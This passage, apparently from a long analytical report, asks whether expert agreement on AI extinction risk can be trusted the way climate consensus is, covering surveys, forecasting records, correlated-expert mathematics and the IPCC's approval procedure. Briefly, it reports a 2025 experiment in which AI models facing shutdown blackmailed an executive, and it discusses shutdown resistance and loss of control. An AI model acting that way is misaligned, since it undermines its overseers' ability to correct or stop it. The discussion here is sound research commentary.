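| 1,321 authors at leading AI venues, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI, with no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 59 leaders in existential-risk work, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34.1% |
| Audience of the Harvard event | Nearly the same question as in 2023 | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |

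The summit's question did not mention AI, so part of the 25% could belong to nuclear war or engineered pandemics.

Professional forecasters are another possible source of consensus. In a Forecasting Research Institute tournament, subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) estimated the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. Even without the highest and lowest 5% of answers, their estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

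The Forecasting Research Institute now puts questions to a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert on the panel gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI does years of research in days, and 28% to slow progress, in which AI remains a useful assistant. A reader of the announcement argued that this summary misreported the panel's answers, so the percentages should be read with some caution. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts' forecasts implied that an AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population is five times as likely under the rapid scenario as under the slow one. Some panellists thought that smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a catastrophe on that scale.

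MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* drew on a much broader group of 272 people, including academics, government policymakers, staff of AI safety institutes and risk managers from large companies. It used the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The experts judged that, if organisations carry on as they are, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. These estimates are higher than the 5% from machine-learning authors, but the two aren't directly comparable, because "catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms. A wave of AI-assisted fraud could reach the financial threshold without killing anyone.

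Surveys have also covered foreign policy and security specialists. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed 350 foreign policy experts, who agreed on little except that governance would fall short. More than 80% expected it to be fragmented, and 5% thought that domestic institutions would keep up with AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* covers 111 national security experts. Its *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that for 61% of them, the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe had already reached the limit they would accept for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute supported the project, so the objection about AI Impacts' funders applies here too.

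Anyone can therefore find experts to support a high number or a low one. The best an honest advocate can do is name the group that gave the figure. Machine-learning researchers are the natural group to ask about how AI systems behave, but the extinction question also involves politics, economics and military behaviour, and no profession covers all of these.

### Tools, agents and normal technology

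Severin Field, then a fellow at a Cambridge programme on AI safety, surveyed experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could always switch off a misbehaving system. People who expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

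Field also asked whether his respondents knew the vocabulary of AI safety. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that agents with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. It underlies most arguments that AI could escape control. Of those who answered, 63% had never heard of the idea or knew only its name. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but in his results that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Of those who knew about "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought that we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

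Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. This is possible, and it would be good news for advocates, since it is easier to inform people than to resolve a disagreement. But the correlations are mostly weak, and only about 25 people in the sample knew scalable oversight well, so the 15% represents about four of them. People who already worry about AI could also be more likely to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from Field's own fellowship programme. In a small experiment, Field gave each participant one of four passages to read, including one by Stuart Russell and a news article that did not mention extinction, but opinions barely changed. The most concerned participants also knew slightly less about machine learning than the others.

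Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, defended a more developed version of the tool view in 2025, when they argued that AI is a "normal technology". They meant that people can keep control of it with familiar methods and that it will change society gradually. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They argue that developing new AI methods into products, adopting them, and reorganising work around them all take time, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor think this slowness gives societies a chance to notice problems and adapt, and they would rather make institutions resilient than try to prevent a hypothetical superintelligence by restricting who may develop AI.

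O'Donovan and colleagues think their respondents saw AI as one more technology, because the respondents worried mainly about how people would use it. The evidence doesn't fully support this, since someone who expects a superintelligent machine could still worry most about the person who gives it orders. And 51% of the respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that can match people across most kinds of work, is inevitable, while 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, but a belief that it is coming counts somewhat against the claim that researchers see AI as one more technology. Those who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%), so what people expect AI to become does seem to influence what they fear.

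The strongest challenge to the normal technology view concerns AI that builds better AI. The delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe occur mostly as a technology spreads through hospitals, banks and government offices, but an AI company can use its own systems to design their successors without anyone else adopting them. In November 2026, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) judged in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that AI's current abilities in programming, mathematics and research make this plausible, and noted that companies are starting to pursue it. Conitzer adds that nobody has a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes. A defender of the normal view can answer that a very capable system in a laboratory still has to act through the outside world to do harm, where there are still rules and off switches. People with different views of AI will differ widely on how convincing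 that answer is.

### What most of them accept and what they dispute

Researchers agree most about harms that people already experience. Given a list of negative effects, the London team's respondents and members of the British public chose the same top three, which were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The two groups differed far more about whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits, with 9% of the researchers and 28% of the public thinking they do.

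AI researchers also widely support taking precautions. AI Impacts' respondents broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserves higher priority. In Field's sample, 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often wastes time. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 AAAI members, 77% of whom prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. They also cite a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 experts, who were more optimistic than the public but also wanted more regulation. Two thirds of their own respondents would hold the creators of AI systems responsible for those systems' effects.

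Agreement of this kind comes easily, because a person can favour more safety research while thinking the danger remote. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth must have agreed both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them.

Most specialists also think that current methods of testing AI are inadequate and that developers should not be the only ones checking their own systems. In papers written for the 2026 summit, attendees widely agreed that present evaluations are necessary but insufficient, and that companies' voluntary commitments need independent oversight. The MIT panel gave developers and governments the main responsibility for addressing the risks, and MIT's researchers infer that voluntary action by companies will not be enough. The big surveys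 of machine-learning authors provide less evidence on this because they focused on forecasts and worries, though 3.8% of the London respondents named the opacity of AI systems as their greatest worry and 4.0% named their unreliability.

Researchers disagree much more about timing. In the AAAI survey, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The existential-risk leaders gave a median date of 2033 for an even chance of AI that could automate more than 90% of the jobs of 2025. AI Impacts' respondents had given 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question was worded. The dates differ partly because AI Impacts asked about every task or occupation, which is a harder test than 90% of jobs, and probably also because AI progressed between the two surveys. Several of the leaders said including manual work had made their dates later.

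Researchers are almost as divided about control. Of Field's respondents, 51% thought that self-preservation drives would emerge in advanced AI, 37% thought that future AIs would be tools without goals, and 35% thought that we could always turn them off. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, with a response rate of 8%, which grouped respondents by their views of both risks and benefits. The largest group, 40.9%, saw high risks *and* high benefits, while 20.6% were simply positive and 9.5% sceptical.

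Even people who work on preventing human extinction from AI disagree about the risk and what to do about it. At the 2026 summit, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more effort on the danger of people using AI to seize power, but respondents overall leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger of AI systems taking over by themselves.

Opinion has probably moved since most of these surveys. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led the study of national security experts, said that it closed before the recent incidents in which companies lost control of advanced models, and that she was sure they would have influenced the results. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Christiano was speaking after an Anthropic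 researcher publicly warned about human extinction in September 2026. Klainerman (2026) collects similar statements in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Like the people on Scott Alexander's 2015 list, these people chose to speak, so their statements can't be used to estimate the view of the whole profession.

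A newer survey offers better evidence of a shift. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, respondents to AI Impacts' survey disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. But the newer question covers only the most advanced systems, not AI progress in general, and people who want a slowdown have more reason to respond.

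## When agreement among experts is a reason to believe them

Premise 2 of the argument from climate is that agreement among experts is good evidence for what they agree on. This is often true, but people also agree because they share a mistake, a source of funding or a wish to look united. Mathematicians and philosophers have worked out some ways to tell when agreement is good evidence and when it isn't.

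### What a hundred opinions are worth

The mathematical case for trusting a majority goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each member has the same chance of being right, which is better than half and independent of whether the others are right. Condorcet showed that the majority is then more likely to be right in larger groups, and that its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

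Real experts rarely meet the independence condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that people who have never spoken to each other can still make the same error because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same methods. For example, jurors who vote by secret ballot can all be misled by the same lying witness. If the shared evidence is misleading, each voter is probably wrong, and adding voters makes a wrong verdict more likely. Even a very large group is therefore only about as reliable as the evidence its members share.

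Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. Averaging n independent estimates divides their variance (a measure of spread) by n. If the estimates' errors have a correlation of r with each other, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r, so n correlated experts are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 100 opinions are worth about five independent ones. A thousand are also worth about five, because the result can never exceed 1/r. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, call it surprising that one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

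A correlation of 0.2 is realistic in at least one setting. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.206 between the errors of ten AI models that were judging other models' answers, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent ones. Nobody can measure this correlation for AI researchers' opinions about extinction, because the right answers aren't known.

Correlation among experts matters most when they all agree. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they were independent, all 14 would be wrong together on about one in 20 million questions. If the hidden influences on their answers have a correlation of 0.2, this happens on about one in 2,000.

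The figure of five is still only a warning, because the formula describes averages of estimates and a majority vote can behave differently. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives the example of a group whose members sometimes all copy a single opinion and otherwise judge for themselves. If 101 experts who are each right 60% of the time copy on a fifth of questions, their correlation is 0.2, but their majority is right about 90% of the time, compared with 68% for a majority of five independent experts.

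### What to look for in a consensus

Agreement among experts can also be good evidence when they haven't reached their views independently. The philosopher Alvin Goldman pointed out that a guru's followers add no evidence by agreeing with the guru. But scientists rely on each other's results all the time, and *When is consensus knowledge based?* (Miller 2013) argues that this division of labour, and the criticism that comes with it, usually leaves them better informed than isolated individuals would be. Miller thinks we should ask what best explains an agreement. If the best explanation is that the experts know the answer, we can believe them. It might instead be luck, a shared error or a decision to present a united front.

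He sets three conditions for ruling out these other explanations. One, which he calls social calibration, is that the parties mean the same thing by their terms and accept the same standards of evidence. Delegates at the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo reached agreement partly by leaving terms such as "reproductive rights" open to interpretation, so we can learn little from their agreement. Opinion polls have a similar weakness, since respondents may understand a question differently and a pollster can change the result by rephrasing it.

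Miller also wants varied lines of evidence that all appear to support the same conclusion, with no contrary evidence that the experts have ignored or suppressed, and he wants the people who agree to be socially diverse, including in who pays them. If population studies and chemical analyses all found passive smoking harmless, but tobacco companies had funded every one of them, the evidence would still be varied, yet the funding would explain the agreement better than knowledge would.

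Experts can agree for diverse reasons and still be wrong. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. An eminent scientist had published what looked like a refutation of the rival theory that bacteria caused them. Physiologists also believed that bacteria could not live in stomach acid, and drug companies earned more from antacids, which patients kept taking, than they would have from a single course of antibiotics. These pressures were largely unrelated, but they all favoured the same mistake. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for discovering their role in ulcers.

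Oreskes, in *Why Should We Trust Science?*, an excerpt from her 2019 book *Why Trust Science?*, reaches similar conclusions from the history of science. She argues that scientists deserve trust because of their sustained study of the world and the social process, including peer review, by which they criticise each other's claims. She compares them to plumbers, whose references a sensible customer checks. She treats a record of exaggeration as a reason for doubt, and money from an interested party as a reason for closer scrutiny. She adds that scientists should be restrained about subjects outside their expertise, which complicates appeals to expertise on AI risk because the subject spans several professions.

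Governments and scientific bodies often try to settle disputed questions by holding meetings of experts. In *Three Criteria for Consensus Conferences*, Stegenga (2014) says that such a meeting should consider all the available evidence, judge it by several standards, and narrow the range of opinion. He finds that meetings are worst at narrowing opinion. In 2006 Canada's public health agency held a two-day conference on whether influenza spreads mainly by touch or through the air. Many infectious-disease physicians doubted airborne spread because of their clinical experience, while many occupational health experts took it more seriously because of animal experiments and mathematical models. Neither this conference nor similar ones elsewhere settled the matter. Stegenga cites the philosopher Miriam Solomon's argument that such meetings come either too early, when the evidence is too mixed for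 agreement, or too late, when scientists have already agreed.

A panel can also hide its disagreement. *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (Beatty, 2006) examines a case from the 1950s, when the US National Academy of Sciences asked a group of geneticists how much radiation people could safely receive. The chairman, Warren Weaver, urged them to convey certainty. Their estimates of the danger differed more than a thousandfold, but in their published report they claimed "no disagreement as to fundamental conclusions". They feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they doubted that the public could handle scientific uncertainty.

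*Masking Expert Disagreement*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes Beatty's point that experts can disagree openly without losing public confidence if they have a good track record on matters of public concern. Without one, playing down their disputes may be the only way to win confidence. People who warn of AI catastrophe have no record of predicting catastrophes, so they have an unusually strong temptation to play down their disagreements.

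AI researchers would probably be wrong to hide their disagreements. Dellsén's *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* argues that open disputes on some questions should raise an outsider's trust in what the same experts agree on. A group that accepts claims too readily will tend to agree about almost everything in its field. If a group argues about many questions and still agrees on one, its members probably demand good evidence before agreeing. The argument assumes that the disputed and agreed questions belong to the same field, and other evidence can outweigh it.

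### Why the agreement on warming deserves trust

The consensus on human-caused warming does well on these tests. It makes a specific claim, that human activity has caused most of the recent warming. Laboratory physics shows that carbon dioxide absorbs heat radiation. Thermometers, satellites and shrinking glaciers show that the Earth has warmed. The stratosphere, a high layer of the atmosphere, has cooled while the air below has warmed, as physicists expect from greenhouse gases but not from a brighter sun. Air bubbles in old ice show that carbon dioxide and temperature rose and fell together over hundreds of thousands of years. Most climate model projections published since the 1970s, once adjusted for actual emissions, came close to the warming that followed.

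These lines of evidence are not wholly independent. Climate models use physics established in the laboratory, and modellers adjust them partly to match past temperatures, so projections published before the warming happened are stronger evidence than a model that reproduces the last century's temperatures. But faulty thermometers would not affect the ice core record, and errors in dating the ice would not affect laboratory measurements of carbon dioxide.

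The consensus also includes people with reason to resist it, such as most of the economic geologists in the 2019 survey, whose field serves mining and drilling. Fossil fuel interests had been paying to make the science look unsettled, so the roles in Miller's tobacco story are reversed here. Climate scientists still argue openly about how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide will bring, which by Dellsén's reasoning strengthens the case for trusting them about the cause of warming.

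### The same tests for AI

The strength of the evidence for AI risk depends on the claim. It hardly takes expert testimony to show that people already use AI for fraud and disinformation, because victims, banks and police encounter these uses independently and without relying on a theory about machines.

A more contested claim is that developers can't reliably make advanced AI systems do what they intend, or predict when the systems won't. Instrumental convergence gives a theoretical reason to expect systems to resist being switched off, but it doesn't predict how often they will, or which ones. Laboratory tests show that some of this behaviour can occur. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put models from several developers in charge of email at an invented company, and many tried to blackmail an executive who was about to shut them down. The researchers had built the situation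 to leave the models few other options, so the result is weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use. Systems also misbehave outside the laboratory, but an incident may be an ordinary software fault, and companies hold most of the records.

Each kind of evidence makes up for some of the others' weaknesses, but they are not fully independent, for at least two reasons. Experimenters look for the behaviour the theory predicts. Developers also train language models on text that includes decades of writing about machines that refuse to be switched off, so a model that resists shutdown may be imitating that writing. Even so, the claim looks fairly well supported, because neither problem can explain why systems fail at ordinary tasks in ways nobody had imagined.

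The extinction claim has much less support. Tests and incidents bear on it only indirectly, because they concern systems that did not escape human control for good. The claim rests mainly on theory and forecasts, and the forecasts are hardly separate evidence from the theory. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance has put a number on the theory and perhaps some test results, so citing both the theory and the number counts the same considerations twice. Asking another thousand researchers who have read the same arguments would add little, as the formula for correlated experts suggests.

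Social calibration is also weak here. AI Impacts got different forecasts when it asked about tasks than when it asked about occupations, an example of the weakness Miller sees in polls, where the answer depends on the phrasing.

### The record of AI forecasts

Oreskes's advice to check references is easier to follow for forecasts of AI progress, because many of them can now be compared with what happened. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI scores on a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected about 13% by the middle of 2022, but the best system reached 50%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, subject experts gave AI about a 9% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it about 2%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The 2047 date in AI Impacts'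 survey was 13 years earlier than the date respondents to the team's previous survey had given a year before.

Experts have also overestimated how quickly AI would advance. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals kept hiring them. Recent forecasts have tended to underestimate how quickly AI would improve on tests, while some have overestimated how quickly it would change a profession.

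The underestimates are an example of correlated error. If forecasters had missed independently, some too high and some too low, their median would have been about right. Instead, most missed on the same side, so asking more forecasters would not have helped. This weakens one common reason for not worrying about AI. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, but distant dates are the kind of forecast that has turned out wrong.

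But researchers who underestimated what AI can do have not necessarily underestimated the harm it will cause. A system that wins mathematics medals decades earlier than forecast may still obey its owners, and faster progress might also help the people who work on safety. The next forecasts may not be too slow either, since forecasters who have made that mistake several times may overcorrect. If advocates dismiss researchers' distant dates because of their poor record, they have the same reason to be careful with the researchers' 5% estimate of the chance of extinction.

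### Who chooses the field, and who pays

Sceptics object that people take up AI safety because they are already worried, so their agreement reflects only who enters the field. Field's survey results fit this objection. On a scale from 1 to 5, his safety researchers averaged 1.57 for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. But there were only a handful of safety researchers, and the survey doesn't establish whether studying the subject persuaded them or they were convinced before they started. Researchers who become reassured may also leave the field, which would make those who remain look more unanimous.

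The same objection applies to everyone else. People who expect AI to destroy humanity are less likely to spend a career building it, so machine-learning researchers are partly selected for being unworried, and neither group is a neutral judge of the risk.

People who already worry about AI are more likely to become safety researchers. That is a good reason to discount a head count of them, but it doesn't refute their work. Many cancer researchers chose their field out of fear of cancer, and we judge their drug trials by how they ran them. A sceptic can repeat an experiment on a released AI model, whatever the original experimenter feared. Changes of mind are also more informative than fixed opinions, especially when changing is uncomfortable. Yoshua Bengio, for example, came to warn about a technology he had done much to create. Anyone who counts people who became worried should also count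 those who became less worried.

The objection about money is that companies profit from alarm. Calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and strict rules may burden small rivals more than large firms. But companies also have strong reasons to play down the risk, since hospitals and banks don't want to buy a system that might act against them, and regulation costs money. Field's industry respondents were slightly less worried than the academics he surveyed, the opposite of what we would expect if commercial interest were producing the alarm. However, he had few industry respondents, and employees may not think as their companies do.

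Companies also influence the institutions where researchers might form a consensus. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) acknowledges that the conference relies heavily on AI industry funding and that industry is well represented among its attendees and leaders. Bommasani thinks the organisers can manage this much as they already manage conflicts of interest in peer review. That may work for deciding who takes part, but it does less to help researchers get evidence that only companies hold, such as the behaviour of unreleased models.

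Miller's tobacco example suggests asking whether a claim about AI would still stand if we set aside everything that interested parties paid for. Almost all the evidence of fraud would remain. There would be less evidence that developers can't fully control their systems, but there would still be some, because academics and government institutes also test released models. The argument that AI could cause human extinction is older than any of today's AI companies, so they can't have invented it. But philanthropies such as Open Philanthropy, which already considered the risk serious, funded much of the later work on it. If research funded by companies needs closer scrutiny, so does research funded by these philanthropies.

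### Agreeing on a fact, a probability or a gap in knowledge

Condorcet's theorem applies to questions with a right answer, such as whether humans have caused most of the recent warming. It is harder to apply to whether the chance of extinction from AI is 5%. The median estimate was 5%, but individual answers varied widely, so the researchers did not agree. Even if they had all said 5%, neither extinction nor survival would show that the number was wrong. We can check a weather forecaster's 5% forecasts by seeing whether it rains on about one in twenty of those days, but no one can build up a similar record for human extinction.

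Experts can also agree that something is unknown, which they are well placed to judge because it is a claim about the state of their own field. The IPCC made such a claim when it declined to give a best estimate of climate sensitivity. The geneticists of the 1950s could have done the same by reporting that their estimates differed a thousandfold, which would have been more useful than the report they published.

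The AI counterpart would be a statement that nobody can yet demonstrate that a system much more capable than its overseers would stay under their control. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it, and so could someone who puts it at 50%. Theory and laboratory tests also give particular reasons to think that control could fail. Without such reasons, sceptics would be right to object that ignorance proves nothing, since nobody can demonstrate that a new telescope won't anger aliens either.

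AI experts could probably agree soonest on facts about existing systems, such as how often those systems deceive users in a specified test, because anyone with access can repeat the test. They could also agree on what nobody yet knows how to do, if the wording is precise enough that all the signatories mean the same thing by it. They are least likely to agree on the probability of extinction, and that agreement would be the hardest to trust. Researchers would first need to agree on what would count as evidence for a higher or lower number.

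## How the IPCC reaches an agreed assessment

Premise 3 of the argument from climate is that a procedure outsiders trust can show what experts agree on. The usual model is the IPCC's procedure, which involves no poll. The scientists write down how sure they are of each finding, then go through a summary with government delegates sentence by sentence. Governments that have agreed to every sentence find it hard to disown the science afterwards. But this also gives any determined government many chances to slow the work, and several are now accused of doing so.

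### Why governments wanted their own panel

In the mid-1980s the most influential international advice on climate change came from scientists who did not represent governments. At a conference in Villach, Austria, in 1985, they warned that the first half of the 21st century could bring the greatest warming in human history. They urged governments to start considering policies, perhaps including a treaty. A small advisory group of scientists continued the work.

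Shardul Agrawala's 1998 history of the IPCC's origins describes a Reagan administration whose agencies disagreed about how serious climate change was, and in which some people thought the scientists had strayed into advocacy. Both camps could accept an assessment run by governments, because those who were worried would get an authoritative report and those who weren't would have a say in it. Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who became the IPCC's first chair, argued that governments should be involved because many countries, especially developing ones, would not trust an assessment in which their own people had taken no part.

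The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. That December the UN General Assembly endorsed it and asked for "internationally coordinated scientific assessments" of climate change and of realistic responses to it, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the panel's timetable. Jean-Pascal van Ypersele, a former IPCC vice-chair, credits an agreement between Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher with making this possible.

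The IPCC has 195 member countries. Their delegates, meeting as "the Panel", decide which reports to produce, agree the outlines, timetable and budget, approve the summaries, and elect the chair and the other senior officials. They do everything except the elections by consensus. The delegates don't write the chapters. The rules require the reports to be neutral about policy, so authors can describe what a carbon tax would do but can't recommend one.

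### From outline to final draft

An assessment begins with scoping. Experts draft an outline of each report, which the Panel then amends and agrees. Governments agreed the outlines for the current assessment, the seventh, in Hangzhou, China, in February 2025. An outline lists only chapters and topics, but it largely determines which questions the authors will have room to answer.

Governments, observer organisations and the officials in charge of each working group then nominate authors. Those officials choose from the lists, and can add other experts whom they know through their publications, as Hicks and Ward explain. A government can therefore promote its own scientists but can't keep them out. The US State Department nominated nobody for the seventh assessment, so a group of universities formed an alliance with the authority to nominate. The alliance nominated 282 people, and 63 became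 authors, as Harvey and Schonhardt (2026) report in *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*.

The IPCC doesn't pay its authors. Coordinating lead authors run each chapter, and lead authors write parts of it. According to the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, review editors advise them on dealing with reviewers' comments. The chapters make up three reports, each written by a separate working group. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II its impacts and ways of adapting to them, and Working Group III ways of limiting it. A synthesis report then combines the findings.

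Drafts go through three rounds of review (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025*, 2025). Experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments comment on the second, and governments then send written comments on the final draft of the summary. Authors must answer comments in writing. For the 2021 report on physical science, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 publications and dealt with about 78,000 comments.

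This is far more scrutiny than an ordinary journal article gets, but unlike a journal's reviewers, IPCC reviewers volunteer, and the main requirement is that they declare some expertise. The review is therefore open to critics, which helps the IPCC's legitimacy, but the number of reviewers doesn't show how many experts endorse the result. Some dissenters have signed up and then described themselves as IPCC reviewers, which is accurate but not very informative.

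### Approving the summary line by line

Few politicians read a report of a thousand pages or more, so the short summary for policymakers at the front matters most. The chapters need only "acceptance", meaning that governments accept them as a whole without discussing the wording. The summary needs "approval", which an IPCC factsheet (2024) defines as "detailed, line-by-line discussion" leading to agreement among the participating countries, in consultation with the authors.

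Delegates and authors meet for a week or more. The chairs show a sentence on a screen, and any delegation may propose a change. The authors then say whether the evidence in the chapters supports the new wording. If delegates can't agree, the chairs ask a few of them to work out a version with some authors that everyone can accept, and the sentence comes back to the full session.

The authors' strongest power is vetoing any text they consider inaccurate, as Live Science explains. Climate Service Center Germany's *IPCC AR6 made easy* likewise says they decide whether governments' amendments are scientifically correct. But they can't make governments keep a true statement, because a sentence without consensus doesn't go in. In Berlin in 2014, governments removed figures from the Working Group III summary that grouped countries by income and showed whose emissions were growing. Some developing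 countries feared that the grouping would be used against them in treaty talks. The figures stayed in the chapters, which far fewer people read.

Quartz describes similar bargaining at an approval session that ran two days over schedule. Finland suggested naming fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, and Saudi Arabia resisted. Norway weakened language on cutting emissions. China tried to remove the finding that emissions had to fall by two thirds within 12 years to hold warming to 1.5 °C, but was willing to leave the numbers in a chart.

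The best evidence suggests that approval is less like censorship than these stories imply. In 2016, Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts of several summaries with the approved versions. The text usually grew during government review and approval, by 17% to 53%, and shrank mainly where the subject was politically sensitive and delegates failed to agree. In the one summary they followed from start to finish, the authors made most of the changes before the final meeting, in response to written comments. One of Mach's co-authors had co-chaired a working group, so the study is partly an insider's assessment, but anyone can check it by comparing the drafts.

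Countries are not equally able to take part in the bargaining. Hughes (2024) documents this inequality in *The Politics of Approval*, along with the tactics open to chairs, authors and delegates at these sessions. A large delegation can send someone to every side meeting, while a small one may have a single person who has to choose between simultaneous meetings and leave before the session ends.

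### What "very likely" means

IPCC authors use fixed terms to say how sure they are. Under a 2010 guidance note, they first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings, without a formula, into a confidence level of very low, low, medium, high or very high. Robust evidence with high agreement should give high confidence, but authors have to use their judgement in intermediate cases.

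"Low confidence" means that the authors don't have a good basis for a conclusion, not that they think it is improbable. If they have enough evidence to estimate a probability, usually because their confidence is high, they can express it with a second set of terms.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
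| More likely than not | over 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC's likelihood terms cover overlapping ranges of probability, and "likely" can mean as little as 66%. In 2021 the IPCC judged that climate sensitivity was likely between 2.5 and 4 °C, which leaves up to a one-in-three chance that the true value is outside that range. Planners preparing for the worst case need to know about that chance.

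Most readers don't interpret the IPCC's likelihood terms as intended. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues showed IPCC sentences to members of the public in 24 countries and asked what probability they thought each term meant. People typically put "very likely" well below 90% and "very unlikely" well above 10%, so their estimates were too close to 50%. Their answers were closer to the IPCC's meanings when the numbers appeared next to the words.

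The guidance note also warns that groups tend to converge on a view somebody has expressed and become overconfident in it, so it suggests that authors write down their own estimates before the discussion starts. This is a sensible way to keep some of the independence that makes agreement informative. But it is only a suggestion, and readers can't tell from a finished report which teams followed it.

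### One sentence over three decades

Every IPCC assessment has addressed human influence on warming, so comparing them shows how the procedure handles growing evidence.

| Report | What the authors concluded | How sure they were |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | The warming so far fits the models but could be largely natural | Clear detection unlikely "for a decade or more" |
| 1995 | There is "a discernible human influence on global climate" | "The balance of evidence suggests" it |
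| 2001 | Greenhouse gases caused most of the warming of the past 50 years | Likely |
| 2007 | Greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century | Very likely |
| 2013 | Human influence has been the dominant cause since the mid-20th century | Extremely likely |
| 2021 | Human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | "Unequivocal" |

The later statements are convincing in large part because many of the same institutions, and some of the same people, had said in 1990 that they couldn't yet tell, and had predicted roughly how long they would need. By 1995 researchers could look for the "fingerprints" of greenhouse gases, such as the cooling of the stratosphere. The rest of the change in the IPCC's conclusions by 2001 came from eleven more years of data, better models and longer temperature records.

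The delegates fought hardest over the 1995 wording. In Madrid they considered more than two dozen adjectives for the human influence on climate before settling on "discernible". The scientists drafting the report had wanted "appreciable", while Saudi Arabia and Kuwait pressed for something weaker. "Discernible" meant that a careful observer could detect the influence, whatever its size, which was about as much as the evidence then supported.

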